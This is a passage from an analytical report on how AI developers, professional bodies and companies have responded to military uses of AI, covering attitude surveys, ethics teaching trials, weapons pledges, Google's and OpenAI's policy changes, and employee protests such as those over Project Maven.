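According to the project document, "pre and post activity surveys" would demonstrate the value of the workshops, but the 2025 report's chapters on practice, findings and recommendations contain no survey results. Such surveys would in any case have shown mainly what students thought at the end of two days. To find out whether the workshops changed students' behaviour, the organisers would have had to follow them into their research or jobs and compare them with similar people who had not attended, but the project document included no comparison group.

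The way students were selected makes it harder to tell what the teaching changed. SIPRI and UNODA selected applicants partly for their motivation, so those who attended were probably more interested in the subject than their classmates. If they later turn out to be unusually careful researchers, they might have become so without the teaching. The EU's own evaluation relied on quarterly reports from the two organisations that ran the programme.

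There is no good baseline for awareness either. In *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025), written near the end of the programme, UNODA still described technical people in civilian AI as often unaware of the challenges or unsure of their role, much as the 2022 proposal had. This is consistent with the finding that awareness has risen, since a few hundred participants could hardly change a worldwide profession. But without a percentage for either year, nobody can tell how far awareness has risen or how much the programme contributed.

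The programme also addressed only part of the problem. It covered the diversion of civilian AI by "irresponsible actors", such as criminals, terrorists or propagandists, which almost any developer will agree is bad. Developers disagree much more about lawful contracts with their own governments, and a student could learn everything in the handbook without forming a view on whether to help the Pentagon analyse intelligence.

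### What researchers said they would refuse

The best evidence on disapproval is a survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. Each respondent considered two of three military or intelligence applications, chosen at random, and rated how they felt about other researchers in their country working on them, from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support). Those who were opposed then chose from a list of things they might do if their own organisation took on such work.

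| Application | Average rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | under 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Military logistics | +0.5 | 6% | 8% |

The researchers therefore distinguished sharply between military work that involves killing and work on logistics, which on average they slightly favoured.

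Among those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid it themselves and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Of everyone who answered the question, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. Employers would have reason to worry if people acted on these stated intentions.

There are several reasons to doubt that respondents would follow through. Threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and the survey combined the two. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, where few of them would ever face an order to build a weapon. They were also asked about a hypothetical employer, which made it easier to say they would resist. Only about a dozen Google employees reportedly resigned over Project Maven, even though thousands had signed the petition against it. The survey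 is better evidence of what work researchers object to than of what they would give up to oppose it.

The survey suggests that distrust played a larger part than ignorance. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average, compared with 1.56 among the American public in a similar survey. Researchers also rated the danger from US–China competition over AI as less important than the public did, at 1.77 out of 3 against 2.52. Zhang and colleagues warn that the wording may explain this second gap, because respondents may have thought the danger real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. Still, rivalry with China is a standard argument for military AI, and it probably persuaded these researchers less than it persuaded the public.

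### The more divided picture from US industry

Aiken, Kagan and Page, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry about projects funded by the Pentagon. Their 2020 paper, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, takes its title from two of the answers. "Cool projects" was one respondent's best reason to accept such work, and the phrase about the war machine was a reason to refuse it.

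Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) reported that about 38% felt positive about working on these projects, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. Because the neutral group is so large, people can present the result in very different ways. CSET's *Silicon Valley should fight its stigma against military work* says 78% of professionals were positive or neutral, but it would be equally accurate to say 62% were negative or neutral. A second survey, by RAND, also found most technology professionals willing to work on Pentagon projects, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*.

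This result doesn't necessarily contradict the opposition that Zhang and colleagues found, because the surveys asked about different things. CSET asked how people felt about a customer and about several possible projects, none of which was an autonomous weapon. Its example of US battlefield work was an augmented-reality headset that would make soldiers more effective, yet respondents still objected more to battlefield projects than to others. The samples also differed. CSET surveyed Americans in industry, while Zhang and colleagues reached an international group with many academics. Both results are consistent with a profession in which most people will work for the armed forces but many will refuse particular tasks.

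A campaign to mobilise developers against autonomous weapons starts with a large majority on its side, whereas a campaign against all Pentagon contracts would have started in 2020 with the support of less than a quarter of US industry. The neutral 40% matter most, because some of them may not have thought about the question, and information could plausibly move them in either direction.

Both surveys are out of date because they predate ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Pentagon's contracts for general-purpose models. The invasion has probably made developers in Europe and the United States more favourable to defence work, while the disputes of 2026 over surveillance and targeting may have made some of them less so. The workforce has also changed, because engineers who dislike military work can avoid companies that accept it. A question about "lethal autonomous weapons"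 would not cover work on general-purpose models that also reach military customers.

### Worry about safety risks

AI researchers have become more concerned about safety. In a 2016 survey, 47% said the field should prioritize AI safety research more. Zhang and colleagues put the figure at 68% in 2019, but they had changed the definition of safety research, which may explain part of the rise. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers a similar question in 2023, and 70% wanted a higher priority. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

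Those figures indicate that many developers believe the risks of AI are serious and build it anyway, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the reason they continue. They may think that the benefits are larger, that someone less careful would replace them, or that one person's departure would change nothing. Telling them more about the risks does not address any of these arguments.

However, many researchers lack detailed knowledge. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the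 least worried.

Supporters of awareness-raising can take some encouragement from this and from another of Zhang and colleagues' results. In 2019, 59% of their respondents agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethics of a paper before publishing it, and support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety. But neither survey can show whether knowing more changed people's views. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, just as physicists who opposed Star Wars had more reason to study missile defence. Only an experiment could show how much of the difference comes from learning.

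### Experiments on teaching

Ethics courses improve test scores. Watts and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, with about 10,000 participants, and found an average gain of roughly half a standard deviation. A typical person who has taken such a course would score higher than about two-thirds of those who have not. But most of these studies tested knowledge, attitudes or reasoning about written cases, and students who reason well about a case in class may still take a job that raises the same ethical problems.

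Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2020) ran one of the few experiments that measured conduct. They assigned 1,332 university students to learn about the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Both groups read an article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. According to receipts from campus restaurants, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

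So a short class can change both opinions and behaviour. Opinions differed by 14 percentage points but meat purchases fell by only 7, so many of the students who changed their minds presumably did not change what they bought. A student who chooses a vegetarian meal gives up almost nothing, whereas an AI developer who refuses a project may lose a promotion, a visa or shares worth more than a house. Teaching would probably have a smaller effect on that choice, though a study of cafeteria receipts is weak evidence about AI companies.

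There is less reason for optimism about people who already have a firm view. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and debate. Neither side moved far. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. The participants were forecasters and subject experts who had thought about the question before, so the result is weak evidence of how a student would respond to hearing the arguments for the first time. But it suggests that arguments alone will not persuade a convinced sceptic in a company's management. In a separate experiment, showing software developers a professional code of ethics had no clear effect on their decisions.

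Stahl et al. (2023), in *Assessing responsible innovation training*, describe broad agreement that doctoral students should be trained in responsible innovation, but much less agreement on how to assess that training. A useful trial would not be difficult to design when a course has more suitable applicants than places. Organisers could choose among the applicants by lottery and, a year later, check whether those who attended were more likely than those who lost the draw to have consulted a review board before releasing code.

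The main difficulty is getting enough participants. A trial needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation on an attitude test, only slightly more than attended the workshops in Malmö, Tallinn and Lisbon combined. Changes in conduct are harder to detect. If around half of participants would consult a review board anyway, and the workshops changed that share by 7 percentage points, the trial would need about 800 people in each group. Two-day workshops for 20 students at a time will not reach that number, but a university could do so within a few years by adding the material to a compulsory course for some classes and not others.

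## Pledges, professional codes and company principles

Developers who object to certain uses of AI can say so in writing before anyone asks them to do the work. A pledge is a public promise by a person or an organisation to do or refuse something. A professional code contains the rules of conduct that a professional body sets for its members, and company principles are rules that a company writes for itself. The three bind different people and fail in different ways, though campaigners often treat them as interchangeable because all are voluntary. The last row of the table shows a licensed profession for comparison.

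| | Whom it binds | Who can change the text | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Those who sign | Nobody, though signatories can disown it | Nobody in particular | Embarrassment, if anyone notices |
| Professional code | Members of the body | The body | The body, usually after a complaint | Expulsion at worst |
| Company principles | The company and its staff | The company | The company | Whatever the company decides |
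| Medical licence | Every practising doctor | A regulator, under a law | The regulator | Loss of the right to practise |

AI developers need no licence, so they can keep working after a professional body expels them, whereas a doctor who loses their licence commits a crime by continuing to treat patients. Few people in software have shown much interest in licensing. The US organisation that sets licensing exams for engineers dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because only 81 people had taken it in six years.

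Licensing would probably have a limited effect on military work, because the state that grants the licences is also the customer. The American Medical Association's code forbids doctors to take part in executions. When North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who did, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to punish them, because state law required a doctor to be present. A government that wants engineers to work on its weapons is unlikely to let a regulator punish them for it.

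### What researchers have promised

The best-known public statement by AI researchers about weapons is an open letter released at a large AI conference in July 2015, which called for a "ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". According to the Future of Life Institute (2015), a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, 20,171 people signed it, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. The signatories compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. They asked governments to act but made no commitments themselves, such as refusing to work for arms companies.

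The Future of Life Institute went further with its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Its signatories called for laws against such weapons and promised that, until those laws exist, they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. When the institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced the pledge in Stockholm that July, more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it. The signatories listed by the Future of Life Institute (2018) included Google DeepMind, University College London, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. The pledge later reached 5,218 signatures.

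Most of these people gave up nothing by making this promise, since nobody was offering them work on autonomous weapons. It was also much vaguer than the pledge against Star Wars, whose signatories could easily tell whether they had taken money from the missile defence programme. The 2018 text does not define "support" or name anyone to settle disagreements about what the word means.

A campaign earlier in 2018 had a clearer target, the South Korean university KAIST, which had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean newspapers reported that the centre would work on autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). Its signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its research until the president assured them that the centre would not develop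 autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They had already asked for this assurance and not received it.

All 56 researchers called off their boycott of KAIST less than a week after the threat became public. They had planned to release their letter on 4 April and had ended the boycott by 9 April, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). KAIST's president had said that the university had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build ‘killer robots’*.

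It is less clear whether the boycott changed any research. KAIST denied that it had ever planned to build such weapons, and the centre kept a military programme. NDTV reported that the centre would work on command and control, navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and object recognition and tracking. Tracking software is also useful in autonomous weapons, and the researchers could not inspect what the centre did with it. Walsh did not object to military AI in general and thought robots ideal for clearing minefields.

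The conditions for the KAIST boycott were also close to ideal. A university depends on foreign colleagues, and these colleagues lost little by staying away and asked only for a statement that KAIST was apparently happy to make. A company with a large defence contract would have to give up revenue to meet a similar demand, and its engineers would have to risk their jobs to press for it.

The most recent of these campaigns, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, returned to petitioning governments. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched it at the UN on 22 September 2025, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They wanted an international agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026 to ban certain uses and behaviours of AI. Unlike most such appeals, it attracted signatures from senior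 people at AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security.

The organisers achieved this breadth partly by leaving out the details. The FAQ for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples of possible red lines, but says the campaign does not endorse any specific ones. A signatory could therefore support the call while opposing a ban on autonomous weapons. The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. In November 2026 governments could not even agree to start negotiating on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed for longer than anything else on the list.

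### Does a general-purpose model "support" autonomous weapons?

The 2018 pledge became difficult to interpret in 2026, when Google agreed that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. US law does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it. The contract therefore seems to allow a use that Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had promised not to support.

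Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over the deal, thinks that signatories who stayed at the company were breaking their word. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) points out that they are trying to build the best AI in the world for a military that wants autonomous weapons, at a company that has given up its power to restrict how the military uses it. The pledge's wording helps this argument, because the signatories promised neither to participate nor to support, and "support" would add nothing unless it covered something less direct than working on the weapon. They may never find out what the military does with Gemini, but Turner does not accept this as an excuse, because their employer agreed to terms that prevent it from knowing.

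The best defence is that this reading is too broad. Armed forces also need processors, operating systems, batteries and textbooks. If supplying an army with a general-purpose product counts as supporting all its weapons, then so does publishing a good algorithm for recognising objects, and many of the academics who signed the pledge were already breaking it when they signed. They presumably meant something narrower, such as knowingly making a substantial contribution to a particular weapon. Supplying a model that summarises intelligence reports does not meet that description. Even a model that recommends targets falls outside the pledge if an officer decides on each attack, because the text concerns weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention". Nobody has shown publicly that Gemini controls such a weapon.

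This defence seems good enough for an engineer who improves how Gemini handles spreadsheets, and weaker for the people in charge. A battery maker does not usually negotiate with an army over how its batteries may be used, but Google did negotiate over the use of its product. The Pentagon was publicly threatening Anthropic at the time for insisting on a ban, so Google's leaders could hardly have overlooked the issue. They accepted wording against autonomous weapons that gave the company no right to block their use. Google DeepMind also signed the pledge as an organisation, which makes it harder for its leaders to argue that they had promised only not to do the work themselves. However, Google itself, which signed the contract, never signed the pledge.

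Reasonable people will probably keep disagreeing about this, and nobody has the authority to decide. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner asks signatories to explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or leave, which is a fairly modest demand. Dean left Google in the summer of 2026, though nothing public connects his departure with the contract. Musk is in a similar position to Hassabis, since Musk's company SpaceX is one of the eight that agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

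A more precise pledge could have avoided most of the problem. For instance, developers could promise not to work on any model that their employer sells to armed forces without an enforceable ban on its use in autonomous weapons. If the contract terms were published, anyone could check the promise against them. But such a pledge would have attracted far fewer than 5,218 signatures, because keeping it might mean resigning.

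### Professional codes

The two main professional bodies for AI developers are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Neither forbids its members from working on weapons.

The ACM's code, last revised in 2018, requires members to avoid harm, including unjustified physical injury. It allows for intentional harm, but requires those responsible to ensure that it is "ethically justified" and as small as possible. This clause fits weapons, although it does not mention them. An engineer who believes a war is just can build targeting software and comply fully with the code, and a colleague who disagrees can cite the same clause to refuse. Members must also report signs of risk, and may have to blow the whistle if their managers do nothing.

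IEEE members undertake to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. This works well for bridges and power stations but is much less helpful for weapons, because it is unclear from the code whether "the public" includes civilians in a country that the engineer's own government is bombing.

Both bodies have many members who work for armed forces or arms companies, so a stricter rule would probably split them. The vagueness is still a drawback. The older *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a joint project of the ACM and IEEE's Computer Society, warns that "without the details, the aspirations can become high sounding but empty". The ACM tries to supply some of the details through worked examples and case studies, one of which is about a defence contractor whose engineers resign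 when it agrees to add lethal responses to its autonomous vehicles.

Codes could still matter if they changed what engineers do at work. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers asked some of them to consider the ACM code and gave a control group no such instruction. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical problem in software, and described what they would do.

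The two groups gave much the same answers. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the university where the team worked, that they were "unable to find any effect" of the code on decisions. This counts against the hope that simply giving developers a code will make them behave differently, though it does not quite show that codes are useless. With 168 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, and reading a document once before a questionnaire is different from belonging to a profession that takes it seriously. A code may also help people who have already decided to refuse, by giving them something more respectable than a private opinion to show a manager. The experiment was not designed to detect this.

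It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research, describes a side result that is more encouraging for people who run courses. Participants who had heard a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it themselves. The comparison used a very small sample, and people who follow such stories may already be more scrupulous. Still, it is plausible that engineers learn more from a scandal than from a list of duties.

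### The association that did not issue a statement

A professional body can also speak for its members in a dispute. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell and others founded in 2024, seemed well suited to this because it describes itself as a unified voice for the field and has a working group on red lines for autonomous weapons and escalation. Its annual conference opened in Paris in February 2026, the same week the Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday to drop its limits on the use of Claude.

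Turner, who attended, is the main source for what happened next. On the Wednesday he asked Russell for a statement, and Russell agreed to try. Before the closing session, Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, told Turner by text message that a poll of members would close on Thursday night, and that Russell would sign a statement on the association's behalf if two-thirds of them supported it, or one in his own name if they did not. In the session, Russell told the audience that the association would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic's right to refuse, and called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". Nitzberg asked for a show of hands, which was almost unanimous.

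The association held no poll and issued no statement. Turner writes that Nitzberg gave him several reasons over the following days:

- the association needed more time to draft a text;
- it did not know which principle to cite;
- joining a news story about Anthropic and the Pentagon had "pros and cons";
- it wanted to improve its procedures for such situations first;
- Anthropic had made its own statement, so another was unnecessary.

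Turner is a party to this dispute and was paraphrasing private conversations. The association does not appear to have answered him publicly. Some of its reasons are plausible. An organisation less than two years old might well have lacked a procedure for taking a position in two days, and Russell had said on stage that the poll depended on having enough time. The proposed statement was also narrower than one might expect. Russell defended a company's right to refuse, but when Turner asked about Google and OpenAI, he said it was up to them whether to take the same stand.

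Google was still negotiating for the next two months, and Turner repeatedly asked for help, so lack of time does not explain the silence in that period. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration partly explains it. A faster response was possible, since the Future of Life Institute published a statement from Tegmark on the day of the deadline. Russell, Bengio and Nitzberg had all signed the Global Call five months earlier. Endorsing a principle is much easier than applying it to a named government during a dispute. An association that has not decided in advance who may speak for it will probably stay silent when members disagree or hesitate.

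### Google's exclusions and their removal

A major advantage of company principles over pledges and codes is that the people who write them also control the product. Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 after its employees protested. A section headed "Applications we will not pursue" excluded weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also excluded surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said at the same time that it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

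The exclusions had some effect while they lasted, since Google cited its principles when it gave up on the JEDI cloud contract. But they were narrower than they looked. In 2022 the company accepted a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion in total, without changing them. The weapons exclusion covered technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. That is not the principal purpose of a cloud server or a chatbot, whatever a particular customer does with it, so the exclusion might not have prevented the sale of Gemini to the Pentagon either.

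On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the whole list. The new text commits the company to human oversight, to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It names no application that Google will refuse. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required the company to weigh benefits against harms.

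Turner objects that Hassabis cannot have removed the prohibitions without changing anything. Hassabis is partly right, because the 2018 text did contain a similar test of benefits and risks. But the exclusions applied in addition to that test, so they ruled out a weapon even if Google thought its benefits were large. Since 2025, Google has been able to decide that the benefits are large enough to justify one.

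There is a serious argument for the newer approach of weighing benefits against harms. Hassabis told his biographer that it is unrealistic to draw bright lines years in advance, because the people drawing them will probably put them in the wrong places. The 2018 principles predate both Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and modern chatbots, and companies should be able to revise their rules. But a company can reach any conclusion it likes this way, so an outsider can hardly ever show that it has broken its own principle. The company's judgement is also least reliable when a large customer is pressing for an answer.

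DeepMind had an older commitment that looked stronger than either text. Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement under which Google bought the company in 2014 specified that its technology would not serve "military or intelligence purposes". The other party to a contract can normally sue over it, but the people to whom Google had made this promise became Google executives within weeks, and they later defended the change of policy.

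### OpenAI's change of January 2024

Unlike Google's principles, OpenAI's usage policies are addressed mainly to customers. Until 10 January 2024 they prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On that day OpenAI published a shorter version, which still barred customers from using its services to harm people or to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The Intercept noticed the change two days later. OpenAI explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency.

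The new policy excluded certain uses, whereas the old one had excluded a type of customer. One can reasonably prefer the new approach because the old ban, taken literally, would have prevented an army from using ChatGPT to schedule dental appointments. Surveys suggest that most AI researchers see a large moral difference between that sort of work and weapons.

But a ban on a customer is easier to check than a ban on uses, which requires someone to watch what the customer does. A ban on uses is also open to interpretation. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve systems that detect and shoot down drones. OpenAI presented this as defensive, and protecting soldiers from drones is easier to justify than most weapons work, but a system that shoots things down is a weapon in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI can also agree on separate terms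 with a particular customer, as it has with the Pentagon, so its public policy does not necessarily describe what its largest buyers may do.

Neither company needed outside approval for the changes. Google dropped its exclusions after less than seven years, and OpenAI removed its reference to warfare less than 14 months after launching ChatGPT. Both companies signed large contracts with the Pentagon in 2025. The timing shows that the rules had not been much of an obstacle, though it does not prove that the companies rewrote them to win these contracts.

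### The drone contest

Google's departure from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest in February 2026 is the best counter-example to the view that company rules are only for show. Google left a year after deleting its exclusion of weapons, and it was already among the successful entrants, according to the Bloomberg report that Turner reproduces.

If the internal ethics review was the real reason, rather than the lack of resources Google cited, then the staff and procedures Google created in 2018 could still stop a project after the text they were meant to apply was gone. Turner, who has little reason to flatter the company, accepts that it has a review process with some power over at least some projects. This suggests that people who want to influence a company should look at who sits on its review committee as well as what it promises on its website.

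The same committee would have much more trouble with a general contract. Reviewers who read a proposal for voice-controlled drone swarms know roughly what the product will do. When the Pentagon licenses Gemini for any lawful purpose, reviewers have no specific use to assess, and nobody will consult them again when an officer finds a new use. As armed forces buy more general-purpose models and fewer custom-built systems, such reviews will catch less, even if the reviewers are just as conscientious.

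### Do voluntary rules delay the law?

Some critics think that voluntary rules do harm because they make legislation look unnecessary. Companies that fear a law have an obvious motive to publish principles, as do busy legislators to accept them. A few years later a company can delete its principles, and by then it may be too important to regulate easily. Tegmark made a related point in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), on the day of the Pentagon's deadline. He praised Anthropic for its refusal but argued that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

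Supporters of voluntary rules reply that legislators need something to work from. A company that has followed a rule for some years knows which words are ambiguous and what compliance costs, and it can no longer claim that the rule is impossible to follow. The organisers of the Global Call take this view and want international red lines to build on voluntary corporate commitments and enforce them. During the Anthropic dispute, a group of defence and AI figures similarly asked Congress to write limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Their letter, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that these limits already reflected the laws of war and the US constitution.

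The biologists' experience after Asilomar offers some support to both sides. Their voluntary precautions served as a first draft of grant conditions, but the laws that members of Congress proposed never passed.

The argument that company rules delay legislation seems weaker for military AI than for consumer products, because it assumes a government that would have legislated if companies had not offered an alternative. There is little sign of this in the talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone on for more than a decade mainly because military powers do not want a treaty. The Pentagon has tried to get rid of company rules rather than use them as an excuse to avoid legislation, and the resulting quarrel with Anthropic made members of Congress pay more attention to the subject.

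The first-draft argument is weakened by the fact that companies write rules they are willing to follow. Anthropic's limit on surveillance, for example, covered only domestic surveillance. Google employees who petitioned Dean in February 2026 asked for the same limit to improve their chances, although many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world. Turner, who organised the petition, later regretted leaving out the wider demand. A law based on such texts would probably protect Americans but not foreigners from the US government's AI. Such texts can also be too narrow in subject. From 2015 to 2018, researchers wrote about weapons that attack without human intervention, but SIPRI reports that policymakers have paid more attention to military AI in general since 2023. The 2018 pledge has no wording they could use for systems that only recommend targets.

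## Petitions and protests by employees

Google wrote its 2018 principles after its employees protested, and staff at large technology companies have been trying to repeat that success since. They usually do this by petition, an open letter to management that colleagues sign. Because signing takes a minute and rarely gets anyone fired, many people will do it, but managers also have reason to doubt how much the signatories care.

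### How a petition puts pressure on a company

Managers often do not know how many employees object to a contract, and a signed petition gives them a minimum. It is also a sign that some employees may leave and some candidates may turn down job offers. Once the petition is public, journalists can report the number of signatories, and the company has to explain itself to customers and legislators who had never heard of the contract. An engineer who thought she was the only objector may also be readier to refuse a task once she knows that half her team agrees with her.

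The threat to leave is the hardest part of an employee protest to judge. More than 4,000 Google employees signed the petition against Project Maven and about a dozen resigned, or roughly one for every 330 signatures. A manager who had known that ratio in advance might have worried less about losing staff, but nobody can count the candidates who decided not to apply.

Managers weigh these costs against the value of the contract and any later work it might bring, so they should be most willing to give in when the contract is small and easy to leave and the objectors are hard to replace. The outcomes of five campaigns only partly fit this prediction.

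| Campaign | Demand | Support | Time | Company's response | A year or more later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build "warfare technology" | Over 4,000 signatures | Three months from press exposure to decision | Let the contract lapse | Maven grew with other suppliers, and Google bid for Pentagon work again |
| Microsoft, HoloLens, 2019 | Cancel an Army contract and stop weapons work | About 50 signatures, later over 200 | Three days | Refused | Larger Army contract in 2021 |
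| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Sit-ins at two offices | Dismissals began the next day | Kept the contract | Contract still running |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | End all work for the Israeli military | Over 1,000 signatures, by the organisers' count | More than a year | Cut off some services to one unit and dismissed several protesters | Too recent to judge fully |
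| Google, classified work, 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Over 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | Same day | Signed the deal | Too recent to judge |

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon had about 1,100 drones in 2017, and they filmed far more footage than its analysts could watch. Project Maven was its attempt to have software review the footage first. Google won a share of the work that September through another contractor, ECS Federal. Google's software was to find vehicles and other objects in the footage and track their movements. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal its role.

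Google said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", and Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, assured staff that it would not fly drones or launch weapons. The petitioners replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with both. Their letter, reprinted in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." It also warned that Maven would damage the company's ability to compete for talent.

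Most employees outside the cloud unit first heard of the contract in February 2018, five months after Google signed it. Nine engineers helped start the larger protest by refusing to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. They refused because the feature would help Google win military contracts. According to a Bloomberg article in Gulf Times, the company's top technical executive responded by postponing the feature, and colleagues who shared their views treated the engineers as heroes.

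About 3,000 people had signed the letter by early April and more than 4,000 by June, roughly 5% of full-time staff. Over 700 academics signed a separate letter. On 1 June Greene told her division that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", as quoted in Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The protesters had asked for immediate cancellation and a permanent ban on warfare technology. Google instead let the contract run to its end, and a few days after Greene's announcement it published principles with a narrower exclusion.

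The case that the protest had a causal effect is unusually good here. Greene had told staff that the deal was worth only $9 million, but Google expected it to grow to as much as $250 million a year, so it had a commercial reason to continue and no obvious reason to stop other than the protest. Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, also blamed the protest. He said in 2021 that Google's managers had been "caught flat-footed" and were not fully behind the activists' agenda (Carpenter, 2021, *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again*).

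It is less clear how much the protest had to do with Google's withdrawal from the bidding for the JEDI cloud contract that October. One of Google's stated reasons was that it lacked some government certifications. This was partly connected to the protest, because Google needed measures such as the air gap to obtain the higher certifications, and nine engineers had just refused to build it. But the air gap was not technically difficult, and Google could have given the job to someone else. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (pbokelly, 2018) quotes a Bloomberg report in which a company spokesman said that Google would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. In 2021 the Pentagon replaced JEDI with a contract that several companies could share, and Google pursued it with the same principles still in force, which suggests that the practical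 obstacles mattered more than the principles.

### Who did the work after Google

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using the algorithms for some months, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. This was messier than the usual account, which credits or blames Palantir for taking over Maven.

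Microsoft and Amazon took on more of the project, and Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, therefore calls the story of a Palantir takeover questionable. Palantir's main contribution was also a different product. Google's software detected objects, whereas Palantir built the platform on which officers see the detections alongside other intelligence. This became the Maven Smart System, which the United States used to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

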